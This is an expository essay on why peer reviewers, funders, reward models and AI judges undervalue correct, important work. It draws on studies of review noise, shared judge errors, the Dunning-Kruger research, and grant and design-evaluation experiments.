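# When evaluators undervalue correct work because they cannot see its importance

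## Missing importance and missing errors: the two ways an evaluation fails

An evaluator is any person, group or program whose score determines what a journal accepts, what a funder pays for or what a training process reinforces. Evaluators sometimes pass work that is wrong, and sometimes give a low score to correct, important work because they do not see why it matters. Undervaluation means scoring correct work lower than its importance warrants, where importance is how much the work changes what others can know or do.

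Science usually evaluates work by peer review. A journal editor sends a manuscript to a few experts, called referees or reviewers, who report on its merits and faults, and the editor then decides whether to publish. The reports are advisory. The *Guidelines for Reviewers* of PLOS ONE, a large journal that covers all the sciences, leave the decision to the editor when referees disagree. Conferences and research funders use similar procedures. After publication, other researchers may cite the paper in their own publications, and the number of citations is a rough measure of how much they used it.

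AI developers evaluate too, on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning, a program produces outputs, each gets a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps for when the scores come from people's preferences. Developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, and then optimise the language model against the reward model's ratings. A reward model is a model trained on human or AI judgments to score outputs. It does the same job as the metrics researchers use to measure a finished system, as Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, except that its scores feed back into training.

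Many reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden quality r and sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)). Training adjusts the values of r to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, points out that the comparisons reveal only differences in r. The comparisons also reflect only what the raters responded to, so a merit that no rater notices adds nothing to r unless it accompanies something that raters reward.

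### Is it correct, and does it matter?

Every evaluator judges both how important work is and how sound it is, often with a single number. Some institutions now separate these judgments. Under the US National Institutes of Health's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, reviewers give most research proposals one score from 1 to 9 for importance and another for rigor and feasibility. eLife, a life-sciences journal, uses one scale of words for the significance of findings, from "useful" to "landmark", and another for the strength of the evidence, from "inadequate" to "exceptional". Its made-up examples include a "fundamental" discovery about how cells migrate with "inadequate" functional analyses, and a "useful" list of genes compiled with solid methods. PLOS ONE asks its referees only whether a paper is technically and ethically sound. According to an archived statement of the policy, editors'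 opinions about likely impact can delay work that later turns out to matter a great deal, so PLOS ONE leaves that judgment to readers.

When evaluators must decide, they have less evidence about a work's importance than about its correctness. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, drew ten criteria from thirteen sets of review guidelines and asked whether reliable evidence for each exists at the time of the decision. They call the evidence for technical correctness "limited", since referees can find some flaws in the manuscript but deeper errors may surface only later. They call the evidence for importance "unavailable", which is a little too strong, because referees' guesses about future influence carry some information, though not much (figures below).

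An evaluator with the right knowledge could have seen some of a work's importance at the time, but some arises only later, when a new problem, instrument or field gives the work a new use.

In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, referee papers from that year's leading finance meetings. Its scores for correctness and for significance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.08. Publication in one of the three top finance journals within two years was associated with higher correctness scores but not with higher significance scores, and the same was true when GPT-5, released in 2025, did the scoring. Only 18 of the 276 papers analysed had reached a top journal, so the estimates are rough, and publication is a judgment by other evaluators rather than a measure of importance. The result is still a problem for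 anyone who hopes to automate refereeing entirely, because a referee guide cited by Lu and colleagues says that most submitted papers are correct and that the decision often depends on importance.

Crossing the truth of the work with the score it receives gives four cases:

| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | Merit recognised | **Undervaluation, if the work is important (the subject here)** |
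| **Wrong** | Error missed | Error caught |

An evaluator undervalues a correct result only if the result is important. A correct result that changes nothing for anyone deserves a low mark, so the rejection of many correct papers doesn't by itself show that evaluators undervalued them. The term "false negative" is ambiguous here because people use it both for correct work marked wrong and for important work marked unimportant.

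### Errors that cancel and errors that evaluators share

One low score for one good paper proves little, because judgment is noisy. Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026), in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, define noise as variability in judgments that ought to be the same, and bias as systematic deviation. A score is the sum of the work's value, an error that all the evaluators share, and an error specific to the evaluator who gave it. If the individual errors are independent, averaging over four times as many evaluators halves the error they leave in the average, but does not reduce the shared error.

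Suppose three referees review a paper with three merits: a new method, a surprising result and a use in another field. If each referee overlooks a different merit, two of the three still credit each one, so an editor who compares the reports finds them all. But if all three overlook the use in another field because none of them knows that field, the reports agree and none mentions it. Adding thirty referees with the same training would make the agreement look more impressive without revealing the missed use.

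The editor does have to read the reports rather than just average the scores. If each merit is worth three points, Anna, Ben and Carla each give six out of nine, so their average is also six. Averaging cancels errors that raise scores as often as they lower them, but overlooking a merit can only lower a score.

Real peer review is very noisy. In 2014 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who had chaired the conference, report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (26%), and that each would have accepted only about half of what the other accepted. Using a statistical model, they estimate that about half of the variation in scores, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did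 not share. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports a similar result from a larger repeat at the 2021 conference, with disagreement on 23% of papers.

Ward and colleagues go further and conclude that the problem is noise, not bias. They analysed 239,521 ratings of biomedical papers on a site where experts recommend published work. Differences in how severe judges were and which qualities they valued accounted for 61% of the variance in ratings. The papers and their journals accounted for 7%, and the measured biases for under 1%. This is serious evidence against reading every low score as collective blindness, but it does not rule such blindness out. The study measured biases related to gender and to the regions where authors and judges work, not whether judges recognise an important idea. Its method also could not detect an error common to all judges,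 because if everyone underrates a paper by the same amount, the calculation attributes the shortfall to the paper. The site also holds only papers that some expert had already thought worth recommending.

A paper rejected because of random noise in one journal's reviews has a fair chance at the next, while a paper rejected because of an error that reviewers share will face the same error at every journal. Two committees that both chose papers by the number of references, for example, would agree perfectly and still choose badly. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that if reviewers must make mistakes, inconsistent ones are preferable, since they keep a single type of paper from being rejected every time.

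Researchers can easily measure how much AI judges share errors by giving many judges the same items. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, which reduces nine votes to about 2.2, and by the same formula adding any number of similar judges would not raise the total above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, but fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes, and neither a different model family nor a different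 style of prompt removed the shared errors. These tests concern right answers and not importance, so they show that evaluators who look diverse can fail together, but not that their shared errors fall on important work, as they must for undervaluation to be systematic.

### Why a missed contribution leaves so little trace

A missed error tends to be discovered when somebody builds on the false result, the new work fails, and they trace the failure to the original paper. A referee who misses a contribution, however, writes something like "correct but minor", which is also what a good referee writes about a minor paper. Readers can't tell from the report whether the referee missed something, and the referee has no reason to look again.

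The decision then removes much of the evidence that could correct it. A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan, and a company never sees the work of a candidate it did not hire. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) uses these examples to explain what statisticians call selective labels, where outcomes exist only for the cases the decision-maker accepted. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) adds the case of a decision-maker who keeps retraining a model on the results of earlier decisions. Without outcomes for the rejected cases, the decision-maker cannot calculate the model's error on them, so a bad rejection rule can look accurate on all the available data.

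Authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence searched for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found 680, including 427 in other conferences or journals. The most cited of these had more citations than all but two of the papers the conference accepted. The search found no trace of the other 584, some of which were surely no good. By contrast, an output that scores low during the training of an AI model is usually not evaluated again elsewhere.

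### Four kinds of later evidence

An exact answer key can establish whether work is correct, but not whether it is important. When a problem has a known answer, or a program can check each step of a proof, a verifier (a program or model that marks outputs right or wrong) can show that an evaluator marked correct work wrong. Lambert describes a now common form of reinforcement learning that takes its scores from such checks. A proof that opens a new field passes these checks, but so does one that repeats a known argument.

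**Later use by others** is direct evidence of importance, and it is usually measured by citations. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between the referees' quality scores and the citations of accepted papers (0.05, within the margin of error). For rejected papers the correlation was weak but real, at 0.22. They concluded that the referees could identify poor papers well but not good ones. Accepted papers all scored fairly high, and a narrow range of scores pushes any correlation toward zero, so the contrast is weaker evidence against the referees than it seems. Scores on a separate question, whether a paper might have a major impact, correlated slightly better with citations, at 0.16.

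Citations are also an imperfect measure of importance. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) note in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* that they also depend on the authors' reputation, the topic and the paper's age. Acceptance by a famous venue brings readers, so the citation count is partly a result of the decision it is meant to test. A low count is weak evidence that a paper is unimportant, since some papers, the "sleeping beauties" of the title, are not put to real use for decades. A late surge in citations does not by itself show whether the early referees made a mistake. Ke and colleagues found that the most extreme cases often became important in a discipline other than their own, so that importance may not have existed yet when the referees read them.

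A stronger evaluator, human or machine, can re-examine the work and identify merit that others missed. This is the quickest check, and the only one that can distinguish merit visible at the time from merit acquired later, provided the evaluator sets aside what has happened since. But a stronger evaluator is still limited by its own knowledge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how, when one model's answers are used as the key for marking other models, the judge overrates models less accurate than itself and underrates models more accurate than itself. Stronger evaluators can also be biased. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), better judges were less swayed by padding and by the order of two answers, but one of the stronger ones still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order. This check also requires a different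 kind of evidence to show that the evaluator is stronger.

An outcome, such as a won game, a repaid loan or a patient's recovery, does not depend on anyone's opinion of the work. A chess player can win with a sacrifice that every commentator condemns. One win may be due to luck or an opponent's blunder, so the evidence becomes strong only over many games, and even then someone has to work out how much the sacrifice contributed to each result. The rules of chess also define success. Most research has no agreed final measure of success, and practical results, when there are any, often come years after the editor or funder had to decide.

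## How an evaluator's own knowledge limits what it can recognize

Evaluators usually have to decide before later evidence exists, so they rely on what they already know. The psychologist David Dunning calls the resulting difficulty the "predicament of the flawed evaluator". Everyone judges other people using expertise that has its own gaps and mistakes. Dunning argues that people therefore overlook their own errors and often fail to recognise high competence, or even genius, in the people and ideas around them.

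Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, hold that the knowledge needed to produce a correct answer is often the same as that needed to recognise one. In their example, a writer needs the rules of grammar to produce a correct sentence, and a reader needs the same rules to tell whether somebody else's sentence is correct. Someone who lacks a rule will break it without noticing. Dunning adds in *Dunning Kruger Effect*, a 2011 review chapter, that this person will also not notice when others do better.

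### An answer key with three mistakes

Suppose a judge marks a ten-question test using their own answers as the key, and three of those answers are wrong. An expert who gets all ten questions right scores 7, because they disagree with the key on those three. Someone who gives exactly the judge's answers, mistakes included, scores 10. A weak candidate who gets only four questions right, all of them ones the judge knows, scores about 4. The judge has scored the weak candidate about correctly, but has marked the expert three points too low and ranked them below someone who made the judge's own mistakes.

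This assumes that each question has one right answer, that the judge trusts the key on every question, and that seeing a better answer never changes the judge's mind. It also assumes that some questions are harder than others, so that weaker candidates can answer only questions the judge can also answer. Under these assumptions, everyone with seven or more right answers matches the judge's seven correct answers, so the judge cannot tell a score of 8 from a score of 10. Seven is the judge's knowledge ceiling, the level of skill above which an evaluator cannot tell better work from worse.

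The assumption about difficulty matters a lot. If candidates instead knew a random selection of the questions, someone with an 80% chance of getting each one right would average 5.6 marks and the expert would still get 7 (ignoring shared mistakes). The judge would mark everybody down by 30% but rank them correctly on average. An ignorant judge therefore has a ceiling only if the gaps in the judge's knowledge fall on the questions that separate the best candidates from the merely good ones.

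The weak candidate scores about 4, not exactly 4, because wrong answers can coincide. That candidate misses six questions, including the three the judge misses, and earns a mark whenever both give the same wrong answer. Let c be the chance that two people who both miss a question give the same wrong answer. A candidate with k right answers then scores k + 3c on average if k is at most 7, and 7 + (10 − k)c if k is 7 or more.

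| Answers actually right | No shared mistakes (c = 0) | Five options, random mistakes (c = 1/4) | True-or-false questions (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4.75 | 7 |
| 7 | 7 | 7.75 | 10 |
| 8 | 7 | 7.5 | 9 |
| 9 | 7 | 7.25 | 8 |
| 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If the candidate and the judge ever make the same mistakes, the candidate's score falls as their skill rises past the judge's. On a true-or-false test, where two wrong answers always match, the expert gets the same mark as someone who knows only four answers. A popular misconception has the same effect on a test with many options, because it leads people to the same wrong answer.

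An evaluator can credit a paper's importance only for reasons it recognizes. Suppose there are ten reasons a paper could matter, and the evaluator knows only seven. A paper with all ten merits gets the same credit as a paper with only those seven. If the evaluator also gives credit for bad reasons, such as a fashionable topic, the lesser paper can score higher.

### Students who graded other students

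Kruger and Dunning tested whether weaker performers are also weaker judges. In their third study, 84 Cornell undergraduates took a 20-question grammar test. For each question, they either accepted an underlined phrase or chose one of four rewordings. Four to six weeks later, the researchers invited back the bottom quarter of the group (17 students, who had averaged 9.2 correct answers) and the top quarter (19 students, who had averaged 16.4). Each student received five tests completed by other participants, chosen to match the whole group's average and spread of scores, and estimated how many questions each person had answered correctly.

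The top students' estimates had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom students. Over all five tests, the top students' estimates were off by a total of 9.2 questions and the bottom students' by 17.4, or roughly 1.8 and 3.5 questions per test. Both differences were statistically significant, though the difference in correlation only narrowly.

These results support the claim that judging and doing draw on the same knowledge, but the study was small, and a correlation from five tests is a rough measure of anyone's judgment. Even the bottom students could tell better tests from worse ones to some extent. The study's main limitation as evidence for the knowledge ceiling is that Kruger and Dunning report the total error but not the error on each test. A bottom student who marked strictly by their own answers would have given a perfect test about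 9 out of 20, but the published figures do not show whether the students underrated the best tests this way.

The students then looked at their own tests again. The top students had seen that their classmates did worse than they had assumed, and they raised their average estimate of their own rank from the 70th percentile to the 80th. The bottom students, who had seen many tests better than their own, did not significantly change their estimates. Dunning's 2011 chapter describes a similar result among medical students who watched recordings of other students interviewing patients. The best interviewers moved their self-ratings closer to their supervisors' ratings, but the worst did not. Evaluators who don't learn from seeing better work have no obvious way to discover the limits of their own judgment.

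Kruger and Dunning also tested evaluation directly, by asking 65 students to rate how funny 30 jokes were and comparing the ratings with those of professional comedians. The quarter of students who agreed least with the comedians ranked on average at the 12th percentile, but put their own ability to recognise what is funny at the 58th. The researchers had excluded one of the eight comedians, whose ratings did not correlate with those of the other seven. That comedian may have been a poor judge of jokes or have seen something the others missed, and a standard based on expert agreement provides no way to tell which. Research evaluation has the same problem whenever it measures importance by expert consensus.

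### Are the best performers harder to spot than the worst?

The answer-key example implies that people will identify poor performers more accurately than excellent ones. Dunning and Jeremy Cone called this problem the "Cassandra quandary", after the prophet in Greek myth whose true warnings nobody believed. *On Identifying Human Capital* (Dunning, 2015), a review of research on how people judge expertise, concludes that most people fail to recognise superior ideas and genius in others. According to the review, organisations therefore have trouble identifying their most expert members and the best advice they receive.

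The evidence for this asymmetry is hard to assess. Dunning's *Vita* (2025) lists no paper with Cone among the publications since 2015, so the experiments seem not to have appeared in a journal, where other researchers could have examined the methods and figures. The Cassandra quandary is a plausible prediction that has not yet been established.

*Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026) describes an experiment in which one group judged whether scientific statements, such as "Pure alcohol contains more calories than fat", were true, and another group judged the reverse of each statement. People leaned toward calling statements true whichever version they saw. Those who knew more science were somewhat better at recognising true statements, but their main advantage was in rejecting false ones. If expertise generally helps more with catching errors than with recognising truth,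 even expert referees should be better at spotting bad papers than good ones, which is what Cortes and Lawrence concluded about the NeurIPS referees. But people who already call most statements true have more room to improve on the false ones, so the task may partly explain the pattern.

A simpler demonstration from the same talk may be closer to how a referee overlooks importance. Dunning's team showed people a list of everyday troubles, such as struggling with a can opener, bumping elbows at the dinner table and smudging ink while writing, and asked what they had in common. Almost two thirds of left-handed people saw that the list described being left-handed, compared with a third of right-handed people. The right-handers surely knew that left-handed people exist and could understand every item, but they lacked the experience that makes the connection easy to see. Similarly, a referee who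 has never struggled with the problem a paper solves could understand every sentence of the paper and still not see why anyone would want it.

### Why more judges may not help

Pooling opinions works well when each judge is more likely to be right than wrong. If judges vote independently on which of two ideas is better, and each has a 70% chance of choosing correctly, a majority of nine judges is right about 90% of the time and a majority of 25 about 98% of the time. But if the better idea is hard to appreciate and each judge has only a 30% chance of choosing it, a majority of nine chooses it about 10% of the time and a majority of 25 less than 2% of the time. A single judge picked at random would do better than either committee. *On Identifying Human Capital* warns of this case, in which organisations trust the "wisdom of crowds" although too few people can identify the best idea.

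With more than two options, the result again depends on whether mistakes coincide. If 30% of judges choose the right answer and the rest spread evenly over three wrong ones, the right answer still gets the most votes in a large enough group. It loses if half of the judges share one misconception. Patton and Dunning report that when people were asked in which season of the American year the Earth is closest to the Sun, only 15% correctly answered winter, fewer than would by guessing at random. Most people think the answer is summer. Respondents were on average about 80% sure of their answers, so giving more weight to confident people would probably not have helped much. The "surprisingly popular" method is meant to recover such minority answers by also asking people to predict how others will answer.

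An editor or funder who reads the reviews, rather than only counting votes or averaging scores, can side with the one reviewer who sees why a proposal matters. But they must first recognise that this reviewer is right, and their own limited knowledge may prevent that.

### Is the effect a statistical artifact?

Kruger and Dunning's paper is famous for its claim that people who perform poorly overestimate their own ability. Across tests of humour, grammar and logic, people in the bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile but guessed that they were at the 62nd. Critics argue that much or all of this Dunning-Kruger effect is a statistical artefact.

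One source of the pattern is regression to the mean. Test scores depend partly on luck, and the people with the lowest scores tend to have had bad luck. Their estimates of their performance do not fully reflect that bad luck, so on average the estimates exceed the scores even if these people understand their own abilities well. The pattern also appears if everyone makes the same vague, fairly optimistic guess, since that guess is furthest above the scores of the weakest performers. A critic writing in Scientific American notes that in one of the original studies the lowest quarter of students got about 10 of 20 questions right and the highest quarter about 17, while both groups guessed about 14, so the weakest students were off by about four questions and the strongest by about three. PsyPost's *Everything you thought you knew about the Dunning-Kruger effect might be wrong* reports that in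 the critic's own research, nearly 80% of unskilled students estimated their ability fairly well.

Dunning's 2011 chapter gives several replies to the regression argument. Correcting for the unreliability of the tests barely reduced the overestimation. Offering students $100 for guessing their exact score did not make them more accurate, and nobody won the money. In the original paper, Kruger and Dunning also gave some participants brief training in logic after a test, which helped poor performers see how badly they had done. Regression alone would not predict that, because the training came after the test and could not change anyone's score.

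In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) ran a more careful test with 151 usable participants. They measured each person's skill on 48 visual reasoning puzzles, then used 90 different puzzles to measure performance and confidence in each answer, so that luck on the first set could not affect the results on the second. Poor performers were less confident than good performers, as they should have been, and differences in self-insight did not explain why they overestimated their scores. McIntosh and colleagues conclude that the classic pattern is a regression artifact. They tested only one kind of task, but the result is strong evidence against the popular idea that incompetent people are especially sure of themselves.

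The flawed-evaluator argument can hold even if incompetent people aren't overconfident, because it requires only that people who know less are worse at telling good answers from bad ones. McIntosh and colleagues found that poor performers' confidence ratings were a poorer guide to which of their answers were right. Poor performers used the information they had as efficiently as good performers did, but they had less of it. This suggests that their judgment was limited by their knowledge of the task, not by a separate inability to reflect on it.

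The objection also has less force against the grading experiment. When people judge themselves, researchers use the same score, luck included, to sort them into groups and to check their estimates. In the grading experiment, researchers sorted students by their own scores but checked their estimates against other people's scores. A student's bad luck on the first test therefore can't by itself produce errors in grading five classmates. If anything, luck puts some students in the wrong group and makes the difference between the groups look smaller. General optimism also can't explain the bottom students' lower correlation, because adding two marks to every estimate leaves a correlation unchanged.

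Carelessness could also explain the result. Students who did badly on the grammar test because they were careless may have graded carelessly too, and the experiment does not separate carelessness from lack of knowledge.

### When a good answer is easier to recognise than to find

A judge who missed an answer will often accept it when someone else supplies it, contrary to what the answer-key example assumes. The 2011 chapter describes an experiment by Caputo and Dunning with Boggle, a game in which players search for words in a square grid of 16 letters. On average, players thought they had missed 18 words, but they had missed 154. Their guesses had no reliable relation to the true number. After seeing the full list, they lowered their ratings of their own ability, so they evidently accepted the words they had missed as valid.

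If the judge in the earlier example has probability v of recognising a right answer that they missed themselves, the expert's average score becomes 7 + 3v. For grammar, Kruger and Dunning's argument implies that v is close to 0, since a reader who doesn't know a rule gains little from seeing a sentence that obeys it. For Boggle, v is close to 1, so the expert scores nearly 10 and the judge's own knowledge barely limits the score.

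Many puzzles are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 and 97 work. Similarly, a reader may be able to follow a short proof even if they would never have thought of its key step. But to check each step of a long proof in a specialised field, the reader needs much of the author's knowledge.

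Dunning accepts in a 2011 chapter that the argument weakens where judging and doing require different skills. Making a free throw in basketball requires coordination and technique, while judging one mostly requires decent eyesight. The chapter cites an older review in which people's ratings of their own performance correlated with their actual performance at about 0.47 in athletics, 0.17 in medical tasks and 0.04 in management. Vanity can also distort self-ratings, but these results fit the idea that outsiders can judge some kinds of work much better than others. Researchers disagree about where AI-produced research falls in this range.

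Making work easy to check mainly helps evaluators judge its correctness, but authors can sometimes make its importance checkable too. If a new method makes a common program run ten times faster, a referee who could never have invented the method can still time the program. Importance is harder to check when the benefit lies in a field the referee doesn't know, or depends on work that nobody has done yet. An editor can then look for a referee who knows more, but that doesn't guarantee a higher score, because experts who work closest to a proposal sometimes judge it more harshly than others do.

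## How unfamiliar proposals lose points

A proposal may be unfamiliar to one evaluator because it lies outside that person's field, or to everybody because nobody has combined its ideas before. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) call the gap between a proposal and an evaluator's own expertise "intellectual distance", and a proposal's departure from all earlier research "novelty". They ran an experiment inside a real grant competition to test how both affect scores.

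A US medical school invited research ideas on endocrine (hormone) diseases. Each entrant worked alone and wrote about six pages. The top 12 won $2,500 apiece, and a high ranking improved an entrant's chances in a later round worth $1 million. The school received 150 proposals and recruited 142 of its own researchers to evaluate them. These evaluators had published an average of 101 papers each. Roughly a third had published on endocrine disease, another third had not but had worked with someone who had, and the rest had no link to the subject.

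Each evaluator scored 15 randomly assigned proposals, which produced 2,130 scores. Evaluators rated the impact each proposal would have on "disease care, patients, or research" from 1 to 10, so the scores measure judgments of importance much more directly than most referee ratings do. The competition was "triple-blinded": evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who the other evaluators were, and applicants did not know who was evaluating them. Random assignment makes it easier to tell whether a low score reflects the reviewer or the proposal, which is hard when funders choose reviewers who know a proposal's subject, as they normally do.

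### Turning distance and novelty into numbers

A professional librarian labelled each proposal with about 12 terms from Medical Subject Headings, the 26,579-term vocabulary that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index papers. The evaluators' own papers already had such labels. The researchers represented each proposal as a list p, with a 1 for every term that applied and a 0 for every other term, and each evaluator as a list e, which counts the evaluator's papers under each term. They defined the distance between a proposal and an evaluator as the angle between the two lists, whose cosine is p · e / (|p| |e|). The distance is greatest (cosine 0) when the evaluator has never published under any of the proposal's terms, and zero (cosine 1) when the evaluator has published equally often under each of those terms and under no others.

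They measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its pairs of terms that had never occurred together in PubMed, a database that then held about 21 million papers. A proposal with N terms has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so one with 12 terms has 66, and if 11 of those are new, its novelty is one sixth. The measure is crude, because a silly idea can produce a new pair as easily as a brilliant one, and a deep idea about a familiar topic may produce none.

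The researchers converted both measures to percentiles, so the effects below compare the lowest value in the competition with the highest.

### What happened to the scores

Evaluators who had never published on endocrine disease gave scores 0.37 points higher, on average, than those who had. On the finer measure of distance, scores rose by 1.10 points from the closest evaluators to the most distant, or by 0.86 points (standard error 0.33) after adjusting for how harsh each evaluator was and how well each proposal did overall. This effect is substantial, given that the standard deviation of all scores was 2.6 points. Scores rose steadily with distance, and the pattern appeared across almost all of the evaluators.

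Scores rose as novelty increased from low levels, then fell for the most novel fifth of proposals. When the researchers fitted a straight line despite this curve, the line's predicted score for the most novel proposal was 2.67 points below that for the least novel one (standard error 0.64).

The novelty result is much less secure than the distance result. Boudreau and colleagues could not assign novelty to proposals at random, so they compared different proposals and adjusted for topic, length, number of references and figures, and the author's publication record. They had the information needed for these adjustments for only 689 of the 2,130 scores. Without the adjustments, the difference shrinks to 0.25 points with a standard error of 0.20, which is compatible with no effect.

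Boudreau and colleagues reply that adding more adjustments generally made the penalty larger, and that the adjustments explained nearly as much of the variation as a separate correction for each proposal would have. But the 689 scores come from only about 49 proposals, with about 14 scores each. Adjusting for each of a proposal's dozen keywords may come close to identifying the individual proposal, so the adjustments would fit the scores well whether or not they captured the right differences between proposals. The penalty for high novelty is plausible, but this experiment alone does not establish it.

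In the same analysis, proposals that opened with an overview scored 1.85 points higher than those that did not. Explaining the context may help evaluators see a proposal's importance, but applicants who write overviews may also have better ideas or prepare more carefully.

### Noise, self-interest or limited understanding?

The researchers compared three explanations, which make different predictions:

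| Explanation | Scores as distance grows | Scores as novelty grows |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy signals | Same average but more spread, or lower if evaluators discount for risk | More spread, or lower if evaluators dislike unknown odds |
| Private interests | Lower if evaluators favour work like their own, higher if they mark down rivals | Same direction as for distance |
| Limited rationality | Higher if experts notice more faults than merits | Lower if evaluators misread new ideas |
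| **Observed** | **Higher average, same spread** | **Lower average for the most novel, same spread** |

Evaluators who knew less about a proposal's subject gave higher scores on average, and their scores varied as much as those of evaluators who knew more. If knowing less only added noise, their scores would vary more around the same average. Evaluators may score novel proposals low because they dislike uncertainty, but then those who know less about the subject, and are therefore more uncertain, should also give lower scores.

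Private interests could lead evaluators to promote research like their own or to hold back competitors. The low scores for close proposals rule out promotion as the main effect, but rivalry could explain them. Boudreau and colleagues therefore looked for other signs of rivalry. A proposal that is both close to an evaluator's work and highly novel should be the most threatening, yet they found no significant extra penalty for that combination. Nor did they find a sudden drop in scores for the very closest proposals, or any difference by the evaluator's seniority or gender. These tests provide only limited evidence against rivalry. The estimate for the combination of distance and novelty was −0.38 with a standard error of 1.06, so the effect could be fairly large in either direction. Blinding does not remove rivalry either, because evaluators can feel threatened by a proposal without knowing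 who wrote it.

The authors favour an explanation based on bounded rationality, the idea that people judge with limited knowledge and attention. On this account, experts notice more of a proposal's details. Applicants state the benefits plainly, but problems with the method are harder to see, so most of the extra details experts notice are faults. Experts also rely on knowledge that fails outside familiar territory, so they misread very novel ideas.

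This explanation fits both results, but partly because it is flexible. If the closest experts had given higher scores, one could have said they noticed more of the merits. Boudreau and colleagues inferred what evaluators noticed from the scores alone, so the explanation needs support from studies that examine evaluators' reasons.

### Why would the closest experts give lower scores?

If recognising good work takes knowledge, one might expect the evaluators who know most about a subject to score its best proposals highest. The experiment doesn't contradict this. The distant evaluators may have been too generous, because judges who know little can miss mistakes as well as merits, as in the answer-key example.

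Some indirect evidence suggests that the closest experts were better at telling proposals apart. Boudreau and colleagues ranked the 150 proposals twice, once by the closest evaluator's score and once by the whole group's average score. A proposal's two ranks differed by 32 places on average. When they removed some of the noise from the experts' scores, the gap between the two rankings grew among the high-quality proposals, which is a sign that the experts were responding to something real that the group had missed. But nobody knew the proposals' true quality, so the experts' ranking may not have been more accurate.

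Boudreau and colleagues contrast their findings with Danielle Li's study of committees at the US National Institutes of Health. Proposals that cited a committee member's work were more likely to win funding, the opposite of what the medical school experiment would suggest. The committees' decisions on those proposals also matched a citation-based measure of quality more closely. Committee members knew the applicants' names and discussed the proposals together, so familiarity may have led to favouritism as well as better judgment.

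Experts can be both harsher and more accurate, and their harshness does no damage if it applies equally to every proposal. But it does when proposals compete for the same money and some have evaluators who know the field better than others do. A proposal in a specialised field reviewed by three close experts could then lose by nearly one point out of ten to an equally good one reviewed by three generalists. This penalises proposals, novel or not, for having well-informed reviewers.

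### Evaluators who know more than one field

Some of a design's value lies in how its parts work together, and a specialist in one of the parts may not see it. In *When Does Project Feasibility Drive Technological Innovation?* (2023), Lane, Szajnfarber and colleagues studied this with designs for a robotic arm for Astrobee, NASA's free-flying robot that does routine jobs for astronauts on the space station. NASA had bought 101 designs from entrants in nine contests. The researchers recruited 374 evaluators through the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com and randomly assigned each one ten designs to rate from 1 to 7 for feasibility, novelty and overall quality. Some evaluators were experts in robotics, some had worked in aerospace, a few had both backgrounds and many had neither.

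In this January 2023 version of the study, expertise in robotics or aerospace lowered feasibility ratings by about 0.4 points, much as expertise lowered scores at the medical school. When robotics experts judged overall quality, they also gave feasibility 28% more weight than other evaluators did and novelty 23% less. People with aerospace experience gave feasibility 29% more weight and novelty 31% less. Two evaluators could therefore agree that a design was original but hard to build, and still disagree about whether it was good.

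Lane and colleagues conclude that expertise in both fields weakens this preference for feasibility, but the evidence is thin. Their test compares evaluators who know both fields with the sum of the two separate effects of expertise. In the simpler models, each extra point of feasibility added 0.157 more to a robotics expert's quality rating than to other people's, and 0.159 more to an aerospace expert's. The correction for having both kinds of expertise was −0.192. Adding the three numbers gives 0.124, only slightly below the figure for either kind alone and still above zero. The calculation is rough because the coefficients come from different models, but it suggests a modest effect. The corresponding change for novelty was not statistically significant. Only 13% of the evaluators, about 49 people, had worked in aerospace, so at most that many could have had both kinds of expertise.

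The written comments support this more clearly, and they give evidence about the evaluators' reasons, which the medical school experiment lacked. Evaluators with both kinds of expertise devoted nearly half of their writing about feasibility to the design as a whole system. Robotics specialists wrote less about the whole system and more about specific parts. The two groups of specialists also disagreed considerably about which designs were best, with a rank correlation of 0.58.

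*Beyond feasibility filters* (2026), the published article on the experiment, covers 354 evaluators and 354 designs. It reports that evaluators whose expertise spans the fields rated novelty higher than single-field specialists did, but rated feasibility about the same. People from neighbouring fields rated both higher. Researchers and a language model analysed 3,007 comments, and their analysis suggests that evaluators first ask whether a design could work and then consider what it might improve. According to the article, single-field specialists are good at judging whether a design could work but overlook improvements that cross fields.

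This supports the idea that an evaluator can miss a proposal's merits because they lack one relevant piece of knowledge. It doesn't show that the higher novelty ratings were correct, because neither version compares the ratings with an independent measure of the designs' quality. The organisers had also told evaluators that NASA's own experts had judged the designs on feasibility and mass, which may have made all the evaluators pay more attention to feasibility.

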